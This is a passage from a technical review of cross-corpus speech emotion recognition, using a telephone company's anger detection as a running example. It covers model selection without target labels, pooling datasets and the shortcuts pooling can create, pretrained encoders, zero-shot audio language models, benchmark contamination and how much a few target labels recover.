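Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, measured how much the choice matters. In seven tests, models had to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans or pneumonia in chest X-rays from a different dataset. For each test, the researchers trained nine adaptation methods with three strengths of alignment and saved 50 versions of the model during each training run. They then had 1,350 models to choose from. The table gives the average balanced accuracy, which is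 the same as UAR, of the models that each procedure chose:

| How the researchers chose the model | Accuracy on the target (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy according to target labels | 90.8 |
| Agreement among many models | 84.5 |
| Best of the existing scores that need no target labels | 81.5 |
| Lowest error on the source | 80.7 |

A paper that used target labels could therefore report about 9 points more than a hospital would get from the best existing method without labels. Some of that difference is luck. The 90.8% was the highest of 1,350 scores, and the winning model wasn't retested on new patients, so the score probably overstates how good the model is. The comparison also included only adapted models, so it doesn't show whether adaptation was better than source-only training.

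Xiong and colleagues proposed the agreement method, which uses each of thirteen existing scores to pick one version of every adaptation method. It averages the predictions of the picked models to replace the missing labels, then selects the model that agrees most closely with these substitute labels. It was better than any single score in five of the seven tests. But if most of the picked models make the same mistake, the substitute labels will contain that mistake, and the method will favour models that repeat it.

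The domain classifier's accuracy is another substitute for target labels. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how attractive people find an image, schedules adversarial training so that this accuracy stays around 50%. But in Zhao and colleagues' example, the encoder that reverses every label would meet this criterion as well as the one that gets every label right.

Published comparisons often mix models selected with target labels and models selected without them. In some tests, *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own model without target labels but compares it with the best accuracy that competing methods reached according to those labels. This favours the competitors, so the new method's lead is more credible. The opposite arrangement would make a new method look better than it is.

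A company can label a small sample of its calls instead of guessing. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) describes model selection as an unresolved issue in domain adaptation and cites a team that labelled 300 target examples to choose its settings. A fair test of adaptation would let the ordinary model train on those 300 labels.

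## Does training on many datasets together solve the problem?

Dataset aggregation means training one model on several pooled datasets. It needs no data from the target, so the telephone company could combine public corpora before its service opens. When Englert and colleagues trained an ordinary model on three real street-scene datasets, adaptation did not improve the results further.

Pooling datasets widens the range of voices a model learns from. CREMA-D, for example, adds the older speakers that RAVDESS lacks. Pooling also changes which shortcuts the model can learn, sometimes for the worse.

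### How pooling weakens or creates a shortcut

In the earlier example of the complaints and sales lines, the codec outweighed loudness because it changed the odds of anger by a factor of 9, compared with 4 for loudness. Suppose the company adds an equally large corpus with the same two codecs, in which half of the calls on each codec are angry. In the combined data, 70% of calls with the complaints codec are angry, so the codec changes the odds by a factor of only 0.7/0.3 = 2.3. The codec still carries some information about anger, but loudness now decides every case because its effect on the odds is larger.

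Training on both corpora together works only if the model can't distinguish them. If the added recordings have a faint hum, the model can keep using the codec as a cue for clips without the hum.

Pooling can also create a shortcut that neither corpus contains. Take one corpus of phone calls that are mostly angry and one of studio recordings that are mostly neutral:

| Corpus | Angry clips | Neutral clips |
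|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 850 | 150 |
| Studio | 150 | 850 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Within either corpus, every clip has the same channel, so the channel can't help predict the emotion. A model trained on one corpus, with equal weight for each emotion, would judge by loudness and recognise 80% of each class. When the two corpora are pooled, guessing from the channel alone is right 85% of the time. The odds that even a quiet phone clip is angry are (850/150)/4 = 1.4, so the most accurate answer for any phone clip is "angry".

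The company's callers all use phones, so the pooled model labels every one of them angry. Its unweighted average recall (UAR) is 50%, compared with 80% for a model trained on either corpus alone. Testing it on held-out clips from the pooled corpora would have given a UAR of 85%, even if the speakers weren't in the training data.

The pool already has 1,000 clips of each emotion, so giving the two emotions equal weight across it changes nothing. The developer has to balance them within each corpus. Cutting each corpus to 150 angry and 150 neutral clips removes the link between corpus and emotion but discards 70% of the data. Weighting keeps every clip, with weights of 0.5/0.15 = 3.3 for the rarer emotion in each corpus and 0.5/0.85 = 0.59 for the more common one, but it reduces the effective sample size from 2,000 clips to 1,020.

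Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, derived a formula for how well the corpus alone predicts the label. Let corpus k have P_k positive and N_k negative examples and a positive share p_k, and let P and N be the totals. If every example gets its corpus's positive share as its score, then

AUC = [Σ P_j N_k (where p_j > p_k) + ½ Σ P_j N_k (where p_j = p_k)] / (P N).

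The second sum includes pairs from the same corpus. For the phone and studio corpora, the result is (722,500 + 127,500)/1,000,000 = 0.85.

Polak and colleagues applied the formula to five depression corpora with 590 speakers in three languages. Between 11% and 52% of the speakers in each corpus were depressed, and from these rates the formula gives an AUC of 0.697 without using any speech. They then trained classifiers on six kinds of speech features. The classifiers had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.73 when tested on the pooled corpora, but between 0.43 and 0.48 on a corpus left out of training, which is slightly worse than guessing. The features with the highest AUC on the pooled corpora had the lowest on left-out corpora.

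Polak and colleagues tested whether unequal proportions caused the gap by removing speakers until every corpus had about the same share of depressed people. With features from WavLM, a pretrained speech model, the gap fell from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing a similar number of speakers without changing the proportions left it at 0.209. The experiment shows that the shortcut had inflated the pooled score. It doesn't show that balanced training works better on a new corpus, because the researchers also changed the test data. Weighting only the training data left a gap of 0.194, so the weights that solve the loudness example may have little effect with a real representation.

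### Pooling and voting with emotional speech

Instead of pooling the corpora, researchers can train a separate model on each one and take a majority vote. Because each model is trained on only one corpus, it can't learn a link between corpus and emotion. *Using multiple databases for training in emotion recognition* (Schuller, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) compared the two approaches on six corpora with three types of classifier. For arousal, pooling raised unweighted average recall (UAR) by 9.0% and voting raised it by 4.8%, relative to training on a single other corpus. If the single-corpus model scored 60%, pooling would bring it to 65.4% and voting to 62.9%. Voting did best for valence.

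Which corpora a model is trained on can matter as much as how many. For *Selecting Training Data for Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition*, Schuller, Zhang and colleagues trained on each of eight corpora and tested on the other seven. For arousal, the average UAR ranged from 57.1% with SUSAS to 67.7% with VAM, a German talk-show corpus. For valence, no training corpus averaged above 54.8%, and guessing would give 50%. Keeping only the half of each corpus that best typified high or low arousal raised the average for arousal by almost two points, but the same selection didn't generally help with valence.

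Modern networks have gained less from a second corpus. Ismail (2025), in *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition*, added 4,900 clips from CREMA-D to the training data for a compact version of HuBERT. Every training set included speakers from IEMOCAP, and the test used different speakers from the same corpus.

| Measure on IEMOCAP | IEMOCAP only (%) | With CREMA-D (%) |
|---|---|---|
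| Accuracy | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| UAR | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| F1, neutral | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| F1, sadness | 64.7 | 61.8 |

The standard deviation of accuracy across the five test folds fell from 3.1 to 2.1 points. Ismail concludes that the extra corpus makes results more stable, but five folds are weak evidence for that, and the scores for anger became less stable. The score for sadness may have fallen because sadness is intense in CREMA-D and quieter in IEMOCAP. Ismail reports that the model confused sadness with neutral speech more often after pooling.

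A separate model from the same study, trained on a random split of IEMOCAP, recognised 99% of the angry clips in RAVDESS. Its recall was 55% for neutral speech and 27% for sadness, and its unweighted average recall over the four emotions was 45.6%, so it must have recognised only about 1% of the happy clips. It labelled most of the excited speech as angry. Ismail didn't use RAVDESS to compare models trained with and without CREMA-D, so the results don't show whether pooling caused these confusions.

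Larger pools need a way to combine incompatible labels. Hayashizaki, Nose and colleagues (2025), in *PUNSER*, trained one model on corpora with emotion categories and corpora with numerical ratings. In such masked multi-task training, each clip contributes only to the losses for the kinds of label it has:

loss = Σ m_t L_t,

where m_t is 1 if the clip has a label of type t and 0 otherwise. Researchers then don't have to discard every label that the corpora don't share, although the model may still learn to recognise the corpora.

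Some researchers train and test on the same pool of datasets, so they don't test the model on a new corpus. *EmoNet* (2026) combines RAVDESS and SAVEE with TESS, a corpus of 2,800 clips by two women. TESS makes up 59% of the pool, so a score on a random share of the clips would mostly measure how well the model recognises those two women's emotions.

### One model for seven languages

Pooling gave clearer gains on a related task, detecting which words a speaker emphasises. *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (Wei, Aneja et al., 2026) presents a collection of 10,000 acted clips in seven languages, each marked by ten listeners under the same rules. Models trained on one Romance language did almost as well on another, but accuracy dropped substantially between Chinese and the European languages. One model trained on all the languages often matched or beat the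 single-language models.

The pooled model had already trained on every language in the test. It also had 8,000 training clips, while a model for a single regional variety had about 800. The result therefore shows that one model can handle several languages it was trained on without losing accuracy, but not that pooling prepares a model for a new language.

### Added hospitals that hurt

The clearest evidence that pooling datasets can do harm comes from chest X-rays. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images from one hospital dataset, then added a second. They made 108 comparisons using four datasets and nine labels. Each test included both hospitals, so the added images came from the test hospital that was missing from the first model's training data.

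They divided the test patients into four groups by hospital and diagnosis and recorded the accuracy on the worst group. Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered that accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. When they kept the total number of training images constant, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

The pattern of errors suggests that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis the hospital alone would predict correctly and fell for the others. A network trained to recognise the hospital could tell one pair of datasets from the other with 99.6% accuracy from an 8 × 8 pixel patch at the centre of the image.

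Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see. This fits the phone and studio example, where the model relies on the link between corpus and label only if that link is stronger than the real signal. But the median accuracy on the worst group was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart. The models were wrong about most of these patients anyway, and a different cut-off for diagnosing disease might have changed some of the results.

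Compton and colleagues also removed healthy patients from one hospital's data until both datasets had the same share of patients with the disease. This improved 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but only 33 of them then beat training on a single hospital's data. Of the 61 combinations that had helped without balancing, 26 got worse, probably because balancing discarded useful images.

### Pooled training against specialised methods

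If plain pooling has these weaknesses, methods designed for several training datasets should beat it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a collection of seven image benchmarks. Each benchmark contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. In leave-one-domain-out tests, every method had the same network and 20 random choices of settings.

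Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods over 45,900 training runs. Plain pooled training averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, the highest average, 66.4% for a domain-adversarial network and 65.5% for GroupDRO. For these scores, they chose each method's settings using held-out images from the training domains. Plain pooled training also beat the best published results on four of the benchmarks, which they attribute mainly to using a larger network, training on altered copies of the images and tuning carefully.

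DomainBed doesn't show that pooling solves the problem. Every method trained on the same pooled domains, so the comparison doesn't measure how much pooling itself added. Plain training scored only 47.2% on photographs of wild animals from new camera locations. The specialised methods may also have been capable of better results, but only with settings that couldn't be identified without labels from the target domain. One test used digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each domain. When settings were chosen using target labels, invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, scored 70.2% and plain training scored 58.5%. Without those labels, both scored about 52%.

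Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* compares plain pooling with eight newer methods for combinations such as video and sound. On sentiment analysis, the best method beat plain pooling by 1.0 point (66.6% against 65.6%), while a model trained on the target scored 75.2%. In diagnosing motor faults, the best method beat plain pooling by 8.3 points. But the method that did best on kitchen videos with sound did worse than plain pooling on the motors, so the company couldn't choose a method based on its results on another task.

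Better pretraining has raised scores more than new training objectives have. DomainBed's plain model reached 85.7% on PACS, the benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a simple classifier averaged 98.6% using features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web. Giving the classifier each image's style did not change that average, though this method is meant for cases where the right label depends on the domain. CLIP's pretraining data probably included many cartoons and sketches, so these styles were not new to it.

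### Why pooling worked for speech recognition

OpenAI used pooling on a much larger scale to train Whisper, a speech-recognition model released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web. On a standard test of recorded audiobooks, Whisper was about as accurate as a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on audiobooks from the same dataset. On other datasets, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average than the wav2vec 2.0 model, but still several times as many as it made on the audiobooks. For a later version, OpenAI added four million hours of audio that Whisper had transcribed.

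One explanation is that emotion labels, unlike transcripts, mean different things in different corpora, and more data can't reconcile conflicting labels. Transcripts vary in punctuation and spelling, but software can correct most of these differences.

*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* gives this explanation some support. It tests models on BIIC-Podcast, a Taiwanese Mandarin corpus in which listeners rated clips by the same protocol as in the English corpus MSP-Podcast. On validation data, a model trained only on English generally scored just 0.05 to 0.1 lower in correlation or CCC than one trained on Mandarin. But the corpora share more than a protocol, since both consist of spontaneous speech from online recordings. The small loss for valence is also less impressive because the Mandarin model's CCC for valence was only 0.27 on the test data.

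Consistent labels aren't enough if the training data covers too narrow a range of conditions. Emphasis models did not transfer well between Chinese and European languages, even though Wei and colleagues used the same rating procedure for every language. In most DomainBed benchmarks, an object has the same label in every style, but accuracy fell well short of what a model trained on the target data could reach.

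Speech recognition also had far more labelled data. Whisper's 680,000 hours are about 1,700 times the 409 hours in MSP-Podcast. Much of the web's audio already comes with a transcript, whereas at least five listeners had to label each clip in MSP-Podcast. So the comparison can't separate the effect of consistent labels from the effect of scale.

### When to pool, balance, vote or leave a dataset out

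For the telephone company, the evidence suggests different starting points for different collections of corpora:

| What the corpora are like | First option to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same labelling rules and similar shares of each emotion | Pool them | The largest corpus dominates training |
| Same labelling rules but different shares of each emotion | Pool them and balance the emotions within each corpus | Balancing discards too many clips |
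| Features related to the label in conflicting ways | Train separate models and let them vote | Each model keeps the shortcuts of its own corpus |
| One corpus has different labelling rules or lowers scores on the others | Leave it out, or give it a separate output | The company loses voices that it needs |

The relative sizes of the datasets can matter even when their labels agree. This may have happened when Gideon and colleagues pooled laboratory speech with a few phone calls. Drawing equal numbers of examples from each corpus during training is an easy precaution.

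Trying every combination of datasets soon becomes impractical, since 11 datasets allow 2,048 combinations. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) faced this problem with intensive-care records from different hospitals. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, they proposed ranking the candidate datasets by their statistical distance from the target hospital's data and adding the closest first. Like the distance measure of Ben-David and colleagues, this ranking can miss differences in labelling.

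The company can check its choice with a leave-one-corpus-out test that compares the pooled model with the best single-corpus model and the vote. It should look at recall for each emotion in each corpus, because an average can hide the kind of loss Compton and colleagues found.

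## Do large pretrained speech models close the gap?

Large speech models are pretrained on far more speech than the 409 hours in MSP-Podcast. *SER Evals* (Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem, 2024) lists 60,000 hours for the large version of HuBERT and 94,000 for WavLM. This pretraining is self-supervised and needs no emotion labels. A program hides short stretches of a recording, and the network learns to predict the hidden parts using the surrounding sound. A developer then attaches a small classifier and trains it on an emotion corpus, either keeping the pretrained network frozen or fine-tuning it too.

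Pretraining might help with a new corpus because the network has already processed many voices, rooms and microphones. But the emotion labels still come from one corpus, and the classifier can use anything in the representation that predicts the labels in that corpus. In the depression corpora that Polak and colleagues studied, a simple probe identified the corpus from the speakers' representations with 97.5% to 99.8% accuracy, compared with 27.5% for always naming the largest corpus. Features from XLS-R, a multilingual pretrained model, did best on the pooled corpora but worst on left-out ones.

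Pretraining also teaches a network about language. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) tested models pretrained on Chinese or German speech and found that they lost more accuracy than expected in the other language. A plausible reason is that these networks convert sound into information about words, and words differ between languages even when the tone of voice is similar.

### Which kind of pretraining transfers best?

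In EmoBox, Ma and colleagues compared ten pretrained encoders by freezing each one and training a small classifier on its output. The encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, came first on 23 of 32 corpora when the training and test clips came from the same corpus, and on 9 of the 12 cross-corpus pairs. Its accuracy across those pairs averages 46.8%, compared with 38.5% for the large WavLM, 37.6% for the large HuBERT and 27.7% for a smaller wav2vec 2.0. Guessing would give 25%. (A chart in the paper puts Whisper at 52.0%, which doesn't match the 12 results listed.) SETEAB, the small network from 2026, averaged 37.5% on the same test sets, so the large self-supervised encoders, WavLM and HuBERT, had almost no advantage over it.

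These results may understate what the encoders can do, because Ma and colleagues used only each network's last layer. The last layer of the large wav2vec 2.0 failed on most corpora, and they left that model out.

Osman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 19 corpora, including many in less-studied languages. They trained a classifier on each corpus and tested it on held-out clips from the same corpus. For nine corpora with matching emotion categories, they also tested it on the other eight. The table gives the average macro-F1 for five encoders:

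| Encoder | Pretraining task | Hours of audio | Same corpus | Other corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | Transcribing speech | 680,000 | 0.757 | 0.197 |
| WavLM Large | Self-supervised, speech | 94,000 | 0.765 | 0.161 |
| HuBERT Large | Self-supervised, speech | 60,000 | 0.733 | 0.157 |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | Self-supervised, speech | 4,500,000 | 0.668 | 0.142 |
| MERT | Self-supervised, music | 160,000 | 0.708 | 0.127 |

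Guessing among seven equally common emotions would score about 0.14, so even Whisper did only slightly better than chance on a new corpus. Within a corpus, an encoder pretrained on music came close to those pretrained on speech. A high within-corpus score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents emotion in a way that carries over to other recordings.

The two columns of scores average over different sets of corpora, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the exact loss. Osman and colleagues don't say that they kept speakers separate between training and test data, so the same-corpus scores may also benefit from familiar voices. They also adjusted each model's outputs for the mix of emotions in the test corpus, and a company with unlabelled calls wouldn't know that mix.

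Whisper's lead is surprising because transcribing speech doesn't require information about tone of voice. Ma and colleagues suggest that its size and its large multilingual training set explain the lead. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Whisper Medium has about as many parameters as WavLM Large. The amount of audio can't be either, since w2v-BERT 2.0 was trained on over six times as much and transferred worse. Another possibility is that learning to produce the same transcript for the same words, whatever the microphone or room, makes Whisper's representation less sensitive to recording conditions, but neither benchmark tests this.

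Phukan and colleagues objected that both benchmarks had left out models pretrained for paralinguistic tasks, which concern how people speak rather than what they say. They tested one such model, TRILLsson, against seven other encoders on five acted corpora in English, German, Spanish and Greek. TRILLsson, a small network trained to reproduce the output of a larger, unreleased one, did best on all 20 cross-corpus pairs. With the better of two classifiers, its accuracy averaged 63% on five emotions, compared with 44% for a speaker-recognition model and 41% for Whisper.

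That Whisper model was the base version, which has 74 million parameters, whereas the Whisper encoder that won in EmoBox has about 635 million, so the study doesn't show that TRILLsson beats the earlier winner. TRILLsson averaged 91% when trained and tested within a corpus, so it kept about 60% of its advantage over guessing when moved to another corpus. None of the five corpora contains natural speech. The kind of sound also matters for pretrained models in general. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) found that they lost far more between music and environmental sound than between corpora of the same kind.

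### Asking a speech language model

A speech language model connects an audio encoder to a language model that answers in text. A developer can list any set of emotions in the prompt, so the model needs no new output layer for each corpus. Zero-shot use means applying the model to a corpus without training it on that corpus.

*VoxEmo* tested two such models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 corpora in 15 languages. Both have about 7 billion parameters and open weights, and they are well behind the strongest commercial systems. The researchers tried five prompts. One asked directly for the emotion. The other four first asked for a transcript, a description of the voice, or both, and one of these also asked for an explanation.

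The wording of the prompt had a large effect, with Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 ranging from 25 to 74 on TESS, the corpus of two women's voices. When the prompt asked for a transcript first, the model's score fell on 22 of the 28 acted corpora but rose on six of the seven natural ones. This is probably because actors often say the same sentences in every emotion, while the words of natural speech can reveal how someone feels.

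Zero-shot scores were below those of supervised models on all 30 corpora that allowed a comparison, even with the best prompt chosen separately for each corpus. But each supervised model was trained and tested on the same corpus. A company without labelled calls has to choose between a zero-shot model and a classifier trained on someone else's corpus. *HyPASE* (2026) compares these two options, with mixed results. On RAVDESS, Qwen2-Audio had a zero-shot accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 33.9% for a WavLM classifier trained on the television dialogue in MELD. On SAVEE, Qwen2-Audio scored 30.8% and the WavLM classifier 34.1%.

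*VoxEmo* also argues that zero-shot answers reflect how listeners disagree. On one MSP-Podcast test set, the researchers combined Qwen2-Audio's answers to the five prompts and compared them with the listeners' votes. The total variation distance was 0.60, so 60% of the votes would have to change for the two to match. The distance was 0.69 for a prompt that usually produced unusable answers, which the researchers replaced with equal probabilities for every emotion. The combined answers were therefore only somewhat closer to the listeners' votes than an even split would be.

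The researchers then fine-tuned both models on each corpus, adjusting less than 0.15% of the parameters. Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 averaged 66.0 on acted speech but only 40.1 on natural speech. It beat the supervised reference on 10 of the 30 corpora. Seven of those 10 had at least 5,000 clips, and none had fewer than 1,000. Audio Flamingo 3 never beat the reference, and fine-tuning lowered its score on 10 of 36 test sets. The researchers used the same configuration for both models, which may not have suited Audio Flamingo 3.

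### Transfer between four English corpora

*VoxEmo* also fine-tuned each model on one of four English corpora and tested it on the others. The table gives Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1, with the best zero-shot prompt in the first row:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.2 | 58.2 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| CREMA-D | 91.1 | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
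| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | 82.4 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |

On IEMOCAP, the gap between corpora seems to have almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on MELD gave 81.6, compared with 82.4 for fine-tuning on IEMOCAP itself. On MSP-Podcast, fine-tuning on IEMOCAP or MELD worked better than fine-tuning on MSP-Podcast. But every score on MSP-Podcast is low, so a small gap there only means that fine-tuning on MSP-Podcast itself achieved little.

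Qwen2-Audio reached a macro-F1 of 76.8 on CREMA-D after fine-tuning on IEMOCAP. The IEMOCAP training data had four emotions, and CREMA-D has the same four plus fear and disgust. A model that never recognised fear or disgust would have an F1 of zero on both, so its macro-F1 couldn't exceed 4/6, or 66.7. Qwen2-Audio must therefore have learned something about these two emotions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have taught it mainly how to answer, which would explain why almost any corpus helped.

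For Audio Flamingo 3, by contrast, fine-tuning on a different corpus beat the best zero-shot prompt on only 3 of 12 pairs. After fine-tuning on MSP-Podcast, the model scored 36.6 on CREMA-D, compared with 59.8 without fine-tuning.

### When the test corpus was in the training data

A cross-corpus test requires a model that has never trained on the target corpus. With large pretrained models, this condition is often unmet or impossible to check. Audio Flamingo 3's published training data includes IEMOCAP and MELD, so its "zero-shot" score on either is closer to a within-corpus score. Fine-tuning it on MELD and then testing it on IEMOCAP isn't a true cross-corpus test either, because it has already trained on IEMOCAP. Qwen2-Audio's training data is undisclosed, so the scores in the table could reflect real transfer, earlier training on the same corpora, or both.

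The zero-shot results are weak evidence that such contamination matters. Audio Flamingo 3 beat Qwen2-Audio on only 9 of the 35 corpora, and those nine included both IEMOCAP and MELD. Nine corpora picked at random would include both about 6% of the time. The evidence is weak because the training data may contain other emotion corpora too.

How to interpret a result also depends on what the pretraining data included. If it included the target's recordings but not their labels, the model had the same information as in unsupervised domain adaptation. If it included the labels, the result is little evidence of how well the model would work on a company's new calls, and if it included the test clips, the model may have memorised the answers.

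Contamination can be unintentional. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) points out that CREMA-D and IEMOCAP are commonly used for both training and benchmarking. The paper reports a similar problem with a different speech dataset. The team hadn't recorded which clips they used and had to rerun their data collection to find the overlap.

*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) reports that existing checks often miss overlap between training and test data because they mostly compare text, not audio. A text check is nearly useless for acted corpora such as RAVDESS, in which every clip contains one of two sentences. Finding those sentences in the training data wouldn't show which recordings, if any, the model had processed.

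### Fine-tuning can also make transfer worse

*VowelPrompt* (Wang, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a transcript and written descriptions of the vowels, without any audio. A program measures each vowel's pitch, loudness and length and describes them in words, such as "high pitch" or "low volume". The researchers adapted LLaMA-3-8B, an open model, in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct emotion label. The second was a two-stage method that also trains the model to explain its answer and then uses reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An answer gets one point for the right emotion and one for the required format.

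The scores below are weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each emotion in proportion to how common it is:

| Training | IEMOCAP to MELD | MELD to IEMOCAP | Within IEMOCAP | Within MELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 46.3 | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.3 | 28.7 | 73.5 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 60.3 | 51.8 | 73.0 | 69.0 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on one corpus, the model did worse on the other corpus than it had before fine-tuning. Adding reinforcement learning raised the cross-corpus scores by 14 and 23 points but slightly lowered the within-corpus scores. A developer who tested only within one corpus would therefore have preferred the version without reinforcement learning, which transferred much worse.

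The experiment doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the improvement, because only the two-stage version had the model write out its reasoning. Some of the loss after ordinary fine-tuning may come from differences in the labels, since Wang and colleagues' example prompt for IEMOCAP includes "excited" and "frustrated", which MELD lacks. MELD comes from the series *Friends*, whose scripts are easy to find online, so the language model's training data may have included some of the scenes. Even the best transfer scores were 9 and 21 points below those of models trained on the target corpus.

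### More emotions and more varied speech

Another approach is to pretrain a model on many kinds of speech paired with descriptions of the emotion in it. Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *VOICENET*, trained a model called VoiceCLAP-Large on about 9 million clips, most of which another AI model had described. The model converts clips and written descriptions into lists of numbers, then picks the emotion whose description has the numbers closest to the clip's.

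This extra training had mixed effects on acted corpora. It raised zero-shot accuracy from 20.9% to 51.1% on CREMA-D and from 25.9% to 32.1% on IEMOCAP, with nine possible labels, but lowered it from 31.9% to 29.6% on RAVDESS. The nine collections used for this training don't include any of these corpora, but the starting model may have been trained on them.

Schuhmann and colleagues also built a new test from natural speech, in which three psychology experts judged whether a given emotion was present in a clip. It covers 40 emotions, including doubt, pride and embarrassment. The experts barely agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.086. Comparing each expert with the other two gave a balanced accuracy of 57%. VoiceCLAP-Large reached 68% against the majority judgment of all three, using cut-offs chosen on other clips.

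The two percentages aren't comparable, because the majority judgement of three people is a more stable target than the judgement of one or two. They therefore don't show that the model recognises emotion better than experts do. The low agreement also makes it hard to distinguish a model's errors from the raters' disagreements on a fine-grained benchmark of natural speech.

### Commercial audio models

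New recordings avoid much of the contamination problem. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial systems on acted English speech collected in May and June 2026. Each speaker recorded the same short script in three emotions, so systems couldn't identify the emotion from the words alone. The final test has 280 clips, 40 for each of seven emotions, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

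Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best of six systems, with 44.3% accuracy, and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 did worst, with 27.9%. The systems labelled 45% of the clips neutral, although only a seventh were. On average, they labelled 38% of the angry clips as angry and a third as neutral. Gemini recognised 57.5% of the angry clips. On this evidence, a telephone company using any of the six to find angry callers would miss many of them.

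One reviewer checked that each clip expressed the intended emotion, but Debaupte and colleagues didn't measure how well ordinary listeners do on the same task. Some of the errors may therefore come from unclear acting. The clips are also clean, studio-like speech in one accent, so real calls could be harder.

Letting a model name emotions in its own words creates a different problem, because its answers may not match the dataset's labels. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) had a version of Gemini label the 535 clips of EMO-DB without a list of options. Gemini's answers matched the dataset's labels only 30.1% of the time, even when words such as "annoyance" counted as anger. Its self-reported confidence averaged 0.82, so a company couldn't use that confidence to find the unreliable answers.

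A voice agent could also respond well to a caller's tone without naming the emotion. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested this with callers who said yes but sounded hesitant, afraid or angry. The researchers work for Hume AI, which sells emotion-recognition software. They gave 15 agents either the audio or only a transcript, and people rated how well each agent interpreted the caller.

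On naturalistic recordings, only 4 of the 15 agents did better with the audio than the transcript, and 10 did worse. On scripted recordings, 10 did better and 5 did worse. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points on a five-point scale from the audio in both sets, although the similarly named gpt-realtime-2 came last at naming emotions in *VocalAffectBench*. Three Gemini agents gained almost nothing from the audio, but they were different versions from the one that had named emotions best. Both benchmarks date from the summer of 2026 and don't cover models released since.

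## How much do a few labels from the new source recover?

Before the telephone company pays listeners to label some of its calls, it needs to know how much accuracy each extra label restores, and whether it could restore as much using unlabelled calls.

Zhang and Yao measured both in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (August 2026). Their models predict how arousing listeners found music and environmental sounds, rather than speech. Three of the four corpora contain music, and the fourth, Emo-Soundscapes, contains environmental sounds. The scores are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the predictions with the order of the listeners' ratings. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

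| Input to the model | Same corpus | Another corpus of the same kind | Between music and environmental sound | Loss, same kind | Loss, between kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed acoustic features | 0.769 | 0.614 | 0.047 | 20% | 94% |
| AST, pretrained on labelled sounds | 0.794 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 22% | 84% |
| MERT, pretrained on music | 0.737 | 0.522 | 0.038 | 29% | 95% |
| wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on speech | 0.511 | 0.354 | 0.051 | 31% | 90% |
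| CLAP, pretrained on sounds with descriptions | 0.787 | 0.620 | 0.336 | 21% | 57% |

Excluding CLAP, moving to another corpus of the same kind reduced the correlation by 20 to 31%, and moving between music and environmental sound reduced it by 84 to 95%. Clip length doesn't explain the difference, because transfer between music and environmental sound stayed close to zero when Zhang and Yao cut the music clips from 30 seconds to 6, the length of the environmental clips. CLAP's loss was smaller, perhaps because its pretraining data included sounds from Freesound, the website that supplied the test recordings in Emo-Soundscapes.

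### What each label bought

They then gave the model k labelled clips from the target corpus. If ρ₀ is the correlation without target labels, ρ_k the correlation with k of them, and ρ_T that of a model trained on the target corpus, the share of the gap recovered is

(ρ_k − ρ₀) / (ρ_T − ρ₀).

| Labelled target clips | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 25 | 34% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
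| 200 | 69% |

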